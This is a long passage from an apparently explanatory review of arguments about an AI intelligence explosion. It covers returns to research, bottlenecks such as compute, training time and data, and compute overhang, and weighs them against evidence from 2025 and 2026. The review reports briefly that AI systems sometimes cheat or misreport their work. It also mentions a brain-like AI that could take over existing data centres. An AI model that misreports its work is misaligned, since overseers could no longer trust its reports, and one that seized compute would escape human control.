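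The reports from Anthropic's staff imply a smaller shortfall. The speedup they reported was growing by about 2.3 doublings a year, a little over half the four a year that a self-sustaining loop needed on the harsher assumption about ideas. Those reports may well be too optimistic. Chan and colleagues also think that AI's contribution is still below the threshold for an explosion, though probably approaching it.

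Naam's article also argues that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Five weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is not runaway acceleration, but it makes this part of his case weaker than it was in September. He had acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

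### Where the equation stops working

In the example with r = 1.39, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Software quality would then be infinite, which is impossible. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this result, and points out that an equation can accurately describe part of a process even if it later breaks down. For example, exponential growth describes a young population well, even though food eventually runs out.

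Ord's main objection is that the equation ignores what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. The equation lets every tiny improvement speed up research immediately, but in practice someone has to build and train the improved system first. Ord proves that quality can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

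In Solomonoff's old model of computer speeds, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until they reach infinite speed after four years. They can reach infinite speed only if they can eventually design and build a new generation of computers in a second, and then in a millionth of a second.

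A minimum generation time also makes a large difference long before infinity. Take the example with r = 1.39 again, but let improvements feed back into research only once every three months. After 18 months the software is about 18 times better, compared with nearly 2,000 times in the original version. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. It still accelerates, and Ord thinks that growth faster than exponential, but without a vertical asymptote, is the default for a strong feedback loop. (He defines r as 1 + λ − β, so his values differ from those of Chan and colleagues, though the threshold is 1 in both cases.)

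The economist Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) is about a different limit, the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. Chan and colleagues cite it for the warning that these equations may fail when research labour becomes extremely large. Economists have tested the equations on growth of a few percent a year. Full automation could take a company from thousands of researchers to millions, and with λ = 1.40, ten thousand times the labour would immediately make progress 400,000 times as fast. That can't be right, because some problems have to be solved one after another.

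Yudkowsky had allowed for a milder version of this in 2017. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only 50 times as fast, partly because they would have to run smaller experiments. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. A 50-fold speedup would still be extraordinary, so Ord's and Trammell's limits count mainly against predictions of unlimited growth and do little to reassure someone worried about a few very fast years.

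### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. These figures are an unusually direct record of how one part of AI research has gone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over every word or word fragment in the test text, so lower is better.

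In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next fragment of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

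Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. The decline in loss should instead slow, then, even if compute grows exponentially. The loss also has a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where it is.

The earlier part of the record looks much more like what Chollet described. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that period, mostly through reinforcement learning and reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Researchers had met diminishing returns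 in one method and made progress with another, a shift that a measure of a single method cannot show.

The break also has less dramatic explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, along with unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. There is some support for this explanation in the record. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 a year later, so part of the new progress only matched what OpenAI had already achieved by making a model very large.

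The measurement may also exaggerate the break. OpenAI's test sample is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Broader measures have not bent as sharply. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesised that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain why the loss breaks its trend and two capability indices do not. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It also falls over time, but Kaplan warns that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

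At the end of 2025, the verdict on Chollet's claim that AI would advance at a roughly linear pace was *mixed*. Training efficiency had been growing exponentially for more than a decade, but OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen slowly and steadily. Epoch AI also found that a straight line best fit one of its four measures of capability, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. In December 2026 the verdict is *contradicted*, because progress has sped up even on scales where it used to be linear. Someone who accepts gw's explanation could reasonably keep the verdict at mixed, since a backlog of delayed work produces only a single burst.

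The larger conclusion, that diminishing returns would prevent an explosion after full automation, is *not yet tested* at either date. Faster progress in 2026 does not show that r is above 1, because the companies were also adding people and chips. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how much each company spends on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the compute used in training, but OpenAI has not published those figures.

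## Tasks, experiments and time as bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input or task that research needs and that does not speed up when the others do. In AI research it could be the computing power for testing ideas, the months that a training run takes, or a decision that only people can make well. With such a bottleneck, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting.

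Diminishing returns differ from bottlenecks. As the easy ideas run out, extra researchers still help, but less and less, and spending more cannot bring those ideas back. A bottleneck limits what the other inputs can achieve, and the limit rises as soon as someone supplies more of the scarce input or learns to manage with less. For example, if a lab's computers can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers already have more than 100 worth running, hiring more researchers adds very little, but buying more computers helps at once. A bottleneck can therefore stall progress even if r, the returns to research effort, is well above 1.

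### The argument in 2017

Chollet thought that bottlenecks would stop any self-improving system from running away. In the passages that MIRI quoted, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that improves itself is one part of a larger system, as software is one part of an economy.
2. When one part improves quickly, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks".
3. The improvement also creates new obstacles. Smarter parts are harder to coordinate, for example, and opposing processes spring up in response.
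4. The system as a whole therefore cannot keep accelerating.

He also claimed that researchers' brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If so, replacing them with better brains would change little.

Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist and that physics eventually makes some unavoidable. But he pointed out that people usually find ways around the others, since otherwise the world economy would have stopped growing when it ran short of wheat in 1200. This is a fair reply to the word "inevitably", but it is less helpful on timing. Economies took decades or centuries to get around many of their bottlenecks, and a bottleneck that takes five years to remove would prevent an explosion that lasts a few months.

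In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a narrower argument against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that no machine could work out how human cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers do not contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and the processes in cells take time however intelligent the experimenter is. This argument is strongest for medicine and weaker for AI research, where the experiments run on computers and researchers can often make them smaller.

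In a 2017 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones put the same concern into a growth model. The economy in their model produces output from many tasks, and more of one task is a poor substitute for another. Machines take over the tasks one by one. Each automated task becomes cheap and soon accounts for a small share of spending, while the tasks that still need people account for a growing share. Farming, the classic example, has become enormously more productive and is now a tiny part of rich economies. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time while growth stays steady, because the essential tasks that improve slowly hold it down. The economists applied the same reasoning to the production of ideas. They also showed that growth can become explosive if machines take over all the tasks.

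### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days' work takes as long as before, so the project is ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI's speed can shorten it.

More generally, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

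1 / (1 − p + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. It gives the following speedups:

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 99% automation can multiply the speed by another ten. A modest speedup today is therefore poor evidence that full automation would have modest effects, but a company could remain at 90% automation for years.

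*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research using the same two quantities. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Simpler models treat every improvement in AI as adding more researchers, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper reasonably calls this implausible. More students would not remove the bottleneck on a task that requires someone of Radford's ability.

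Bottlenecks can also stop an acceleration after it has begun. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that can improve only some of the algorithms used in training. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute that one of them needs, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They call the result a "growth spurt" and consider spurts likely, because AI is probably better at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than at finding new model designs. Observers could easily mistake the early part of a spurt for the start of an explosion.

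Amdahl's law assumes that people do not change how they work, which matters for two guesses Yudkowsky made in the MIRI reply. He expected a 50-fold speedup from researchers who think a thousand times faster, and at most a fivefold speedup from processors that are a thousand times faster. Under the law, a 50-fold gain means that thinking takes up 98% of the time, and a gain close to fivefold means that computing takes up almost 80%, so the two shares add up to more than 100%. Both gains are possible if researchers adapt, running smaller experiments when computing power is scarce and trying more things by brute force when it is plentiful.

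### When labour replaces compute

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. The standard formula for combining the two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function, is

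F = [γ · K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ) · L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

Start with K and L both equal to 1, so that F is also 1. Ten times the labour raises F to 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to nothing and F approaches 2. Unlimited free researchers would therefore at most double the research effort. (This is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work automated.)

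At other elasticities, still with equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, the formula gives these increases in research effort:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The rows hardly differ at ten times the labour, but they differ greatly at a thousand times. Full automation could multiply a company's research labour by at least a thousand. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. If a day's research takes roughly half a million tokens, that is enough to run 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's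 models. Today's leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so each AI researcher would have only a tiny fraction of the experimental compute that a human researcher has now.

Research effort has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1, and that ceiling can be high. At 0.8 it is 16 times the original research effort, and at 0.9 it is 512 times. Either would be an enormous acceleration by ordinary standards, though it would eventually end. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out unlimited growth from software alone, but it is much weaker evidence against several years of progress in a few months.

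### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 should end up with four times as much compute per employee, while a company with an elasticity of zero should keep the same ratio.

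Much of the data required guesswork. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts where they could, and from job adverts and salary websites elsewhere. Their weakest figure is for research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

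They then estimated the elasticity in two ways:

- **Total compute.** What matters for research is the total amount of compute available for experiments. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour a very good substitute for compute.
- **Frontier experiments.** What matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour almost useless without more experiments.

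The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose a company's research compute grows tenfold, but so does the compute needed to train its best model. The company has far more total compute for research, but it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Although a single computation became cheaper between 2014 and 2024, a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

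The two versions also imply different conditions for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With equal weights, an r of 1.39 would give only 0.70. If the elasticity is below 1, growth without limit requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could already cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

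They checked their results with different subsets of the data and different ways of measuring prices. The frontier-experiments estimates stayed near or below zero. The total-compute estimates moved more, falling to 1.49 for the years since 2020 and to 0.89 with another measure of compute prices. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. But with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at around 300 times the original effort, so being below 1 makes little practical difference in this case.

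The assumed ratio is a more serious problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data. The frontier-experiments version therefore has no data on companies choosing to run more or fewer of them, and its estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed over time. They also argue that if the total-compute version were correct, taking training compute into account should not have changed its estimate. That argument would be sound if the two kinds of compute had been measured independently, but the research figures are just the training figures divided by three.

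A later estimate from Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Epoch probably drew the line between research and training differently, but the gap between the estimates shows how little outsiders know about the most important input in the calculation.

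### Whether small experiments are enough

The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and better price data would not settle it. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to let experiments use less compute, as they have in the past. Whitfill and Wu respond in effect that the same algorithms also make the frontier models more powerful. If informative experiments have to keep up with those models, they grow enough to cancel the savings.

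Researchers already avoid running most experiments at full size. They train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with scale, and extend the curve. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small models is already possible and that more research might improve it. But shrinking experiments by a fixed factor does not remove the bottleneck. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are always good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that number stops growing if the stock of chips stops growing. AI researchers would then have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments. They might be good at this, because they can check their extrapolations against past training runs.

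Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic improvements had made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over three years, these rates compound to about 3.4-fold and 16-fold. Much of the progress was therefore worth little at small scale. Researchers may still have been able to discover it there, since a method that helps slightly more with each increase in model size shows some sign of this in small experiments. But some methods may show no benefit until a model is large, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could eventually have improved algorithms that need more compute than it has.

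The most direct test would be for a company to randomly vary the labour and compute it gives its research teams and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Varying AI labour would be cheaper than varying human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask the company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

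The survey would be less informative than it sounds. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager can judge progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Multiplying the researchers by a hundred would raise effort to about 2, 10 or 30 times its original level, which would be easy to tell apart, but no manager has experienced such an increase. An experiment with very large teams of AI agents and a fixed compute budget looks more promising than either survey question.

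The events of 2026 provide a rough substitute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's doubled pace of progress. If labour were useless without more frontier experiments, the large increase in AI labour should have achieved almost nothing. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it does little to show whether the true value is 0.7 or 2. That difference will matter far more if labour grows another thousandfold.

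### Training runs and the supply of data

A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. If every improvement required a new run, a company could complete the feedback loop only about four times a year. Eth and Davidson consider training time one of the two main obstacles to a software-driven intelligence explosion, along with the fixed amount of compute for experiments.

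Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run, for instance with more reinforcement learning or better tools, or by using better algorithms to make the run itself shorter. If training becomes four times as efficient, a run that took three months can produce an equally good model in about three weeks. But a company that uses the whole gain to finish sooner does not get a better model from that run. Companies therefore have to divide each gain between speed and quality, so progress can accelerate, but more slowly than if new models appeared instantly.

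OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, so training time does not prevent a company from releasing models in quick succession. The training runs may still have been long, because a company can prepare several models at once and base more than one release on the same pretrained model.

Some research also has to happen in order, because each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this limit as an objection to the simplest model of the feedback loop. A million researchers can explore a million ideas at the same time, but a chain of ten week-long experiments still takes them at least ten weeks if each must wait for the one before. They could save time by making each experiment shorter, or by guessing the results and preparing for several outcomes in advance.

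Data is another bottleneck. Models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and people do not write faster when AI improves. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have largely got around the shortage by using reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. AI research has a similar advantage, since agents can test whether a change to the training code helps. Kelly's argument still largely applies in biology, where feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments that are slow, expensive and noisy.

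Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of training data, existing text and tasks for reinforcement learning. Filtering text more carefully is probably a one-time gain, because the supply of text is limited. Reinforcement learning tasks could be easier to expand, and AI systems could help to design them. An AI research effort might therefore produce much of its own training data, but mostly for skills that a computer can check. AI progress could then accelerate rapidly in mathematics and software while being much slower in other areas.

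### Loops that outrun a bottleneck

Most of these arguments hold everything except software fixed, but AI could also help design chips, build factories and raise the money to pay for them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive. They find a technological feedback, in which better software helps hardware research and vice versa, and an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research in every sector.

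Software and hardware progress can accelerate together even if each would fade on its own. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a 10% improvement in software makes further software improvements arrive 8% faster. Software progress on its own would then fade, because the speedup would have to exceed 10% to raise the percentage growth rate. Suppose the same is true of hardware, but that a 10% improvement in either one also makes improvements in the other arrive 3% faster. If both improve by 10%, each then advances about 11% faster, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

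In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, which is best read as a rough estimate of the time until growth becomes extremely fast. The simulation also lets hardware and investment grow, so it is a poor guide to how much software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

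They find that tasks that resist automation do not prevent explosive growth in their model, provided that automation advances fast enough. Amdahl's law helps explain why. If people still do 10% of the work, the maximum speedup is tenfold. If that share halves every year, the maximum doubles every year, to 20, 40 and 80 times. But if the share shrinks by only a tenth each year, the maximum takes more than six years to double.

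This is a good answer to Chollet's claim that a new bottleneck always appears, because a series of short-lived bottlenecks need not slow progress much. But the speed of automation is an assumption of the model. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how strongly they would hold back the rest. In a review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

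### Which bottlenecks have appeared

Chollet claimed that speeding up one part of a system exposes constraints elsewhere, and later evidence bears this out. By the end of 2025, AI had made writing code take much less work, but nobody had shown that AI research as a whole was faster. In December 2026, each Anthropic engineer was merging about eight times as much code as in 2024, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

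The constraint may now be shifting towards computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so the growth is less dramatic than it sounds. But these models use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and the two will compete more for chips if AI labour keeps growing faster than the chip supply.

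His stronger claim, that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, was *mixed* at the end of 2025 and is *contradicted* in December 2026. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution to research, which is hard to explain if extra thinking adds almost nothing. For readers who doubt METR's redacted evidence, the verdict remains mixed. Of the bottlenecks, human labour on well-specified tasks has weakened most in 2026. The need for human demonstrations has also weakened, at least in mathematics and programming, where models have now found results that no person could have shown them.

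The more severe limits are *not yet tested* at either date. The projected shortage of internet text is still more than a year away. Nobody has combined a vastly larger AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips, so the claim that experiments would then cap progress has not been properly tested. The limit from training time, which matters most once the research between training runs takes days instead of months, has not been properly tested either.

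The claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks would hold back an otherwise automated company also belongs in this group, although some of those tasks are easy to identify today. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done, so people have to spend time checking their work. But the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI could handle projects that take a person several months. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, whether the remaining tasks hold back progress depends on whether they disappear or merely become fewer.

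Tracking how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity could reveal a bottleneck as it develops. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, the gain would average only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the gain per point has probably been rising. If it began to fall while the models kept improving, something other than intelligence would be holding research back.

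## Compute overhang

A shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, but many earlier writers worried about a surplus, called a compute overhang. In an overhang, a new AI method could immediately use computing capacity that already exists or that companies can buy quickly. AI might then improve enormously before anyone could build another chip factory.

Three different ideas go by this name:

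- Idle hardware: the world already has enough chips for powerful AI, but they do other work or none, because nobody has found the right algorithm.
- Room to spend: developers use few chips while a method is unproven, and buy far more as soon as it works.
- Mass copying: training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training can run a huge number of copies.

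Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, combined idle hardware with mass copying:

1. Computing power keeps doubling at its usual pace (Moore's law, roughly every two years).
2. The algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" and arrive late.
3. By then, a great deal of cheap computing power has built up.
4. AIs copy themselves across it, soon outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster.

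According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard a system is to improve. He thought hardware's recalcitrance could be low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

Hardware would sit idle only if the software for powerful AI came late and weaker AI didn't use the hardware in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) described the alternative, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap. The first powerful AI would then be very expensive, and therefore rare.

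### A human mind on a desktop computer

Yudkowsky held an extreme version of this view. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. He thought a superintelligent designer could build such a mind to run on substantially less computing power.

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain are far higher. The lowest collected by AI Impacts, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and the median is 10<sup>18</sup>. A good desktop processor in 2008 could perform about 10<sup>11</sup> at most, so Yudkowsky's estimate was some 300 times below even Moravec's. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons were a mistake. *Computing overhang*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives a common reason: evolution produced the brain's algorithms,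 and they are very unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI.

His main evidence was a comparison of chimpanzees and humans, which Sotala (2017) repeated in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Natural selection can enlarge a brain quickly, so if size had been enough, getting from chimpanzee to human intelligence would have taken much less time. Better algorithms must have mattered too. Since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware. Sotala accepted that a shortage of hardware could limit an AI, but suggested that an AI that first became an expert in programming and theoretical computer science might be able to rewrite its algorithms to need less.

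This evidence is a weak guide to how much computing power the first human-level machine will need. Evolution had been refining the chimpanzee's brain for hundreds of millions of years before the last fourfold increase in size. AI developers have no such design to start from, and they might need a great deal of computing power to compensate.

A commenter on the reading-group guide also questioned whether hardware would sit idle, asking why a project close to human level would not already be using lots of it, if hardware is cheap and useful and can partly replace good software. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise argued that any promising AI would probably already be running on nearly as much hardware as its developers could plausibly provide. Another commenter suggested that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that extra hardware would not help until someone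 found it. The same commenter admitted that this assumes a sudden jump in algorithms, when the overhang was supposed to explain why there would be a jump.

### How researchers used up the spare chips

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated how much computing power the largest training runs had used. Where possible, the researchers counted the operations in a model and multiplied by the amount of training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of full speed. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

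"AI and Compute", a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers learning to use more chips in parallel and organisations being willing to pay for them.

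There had been a small overhang. Before 2012 few AI researchers used graphics chips, although video games had already made these chips powerful and cheap. Training AlexNet took only two of them and five or six days. By 2014 researchers were using up to eight at a time, then 10 to 100, and then many more once they found better ways to divide the work. But they started using this hardware gradually over several years, while AI was still far below human level, rather than all at once after AI had reached that level.

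Ten months later, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) put this into a longer history. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method eventually overtakes the program by using much more computation. For example, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs.

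Sutton still thought algorithms matter, and that search and learning had succeeded because both keep improving as computers become more powerful. He attributed this pattern to the falling price of computation, but that explanation is incomplete. OpenAI's figures show that larger budgets and parallel training had contributed far more than falling prices since 2012.

Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power, while Hanson argued that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods more vigorously. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged Hanson right and Yudkowsky "quite wrong". According to the post, even Keen Technologies, a startup that uses little compute by today's standards, needs machines more powerful than any supercomputer of 2008.

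The larger companies use all the chips they can get. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of graphics chips and would have to install tens of thousands more before offering the model to most subscribers. The claim that hardware would lie idle until someone found the algorithm for general AI is therefore *contradicted* at the end of 2025 and in December 2026.

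Whether a human-level mind could run on an old desktop is *not yet tested*. Yudkowsky later blamed the need for huge amounts of compute on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", a claim nobody can check until there are much better researchers. Some evidence supports his view. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. The first system to reach a given level evidently uses far more compute than the task requires. But developers found more efficient versions only after someone had built that first system.

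Byrnes, whose retrospective describes the original foom scenario, still expects a different, more brain-like kind of AI to need very little computing power. If he is right, today's data centres are a compute overhang, because such an AI could take them over even though they are already in use.

### Forecasts that the trend would end

OpenAI also argued that there was room to spend more on training. It estimated that the hardware behind the largest training runs of 2018 had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies used most of their AI chips to run finished models, and could redirect those chips to training or buy many more. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

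Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, answered that the money would soon run out. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, but chips took 4 to 12 years to become ten times cheaper. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Carey then asked how long it would take to reach the most that anyone might pay:

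| Who pays | Most they might spend on one experiment | Time until the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 years |
| The US government | $200 billion (1% of GDP) | 5 to 6 years |
| The US government, with specialised chips that cut costs another 1,000-fold | $200 billion | 8 to 10 years |

OpenAI's Greg Brockman had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years. Carey called this a bold prediction because private companies would have dropped out by then.

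The trend had already ended. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day), about twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. Brockman's forecast is *contradicted* and Carey's is *borne out* at both dates, but not for the reason Carey gave, since a run twice the size of AlphaGo Zero's cost perhaps a thousandth of what a large company could afford.

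More likely, nobody yet had a method worth spending a thousand times more money on. GPT-3 provided one, because it was a larger version of an existing language model and could do many new things. Investment followed, and Chan and colleagues report that the leading AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Carey puts those programmes at about 1% and 0.5% of GDP at their peaks, so this would mean more than $450 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. That is over twice Carey's limit for the US government, but it is spread across an industry's data centres rather than spent on a single experiment.

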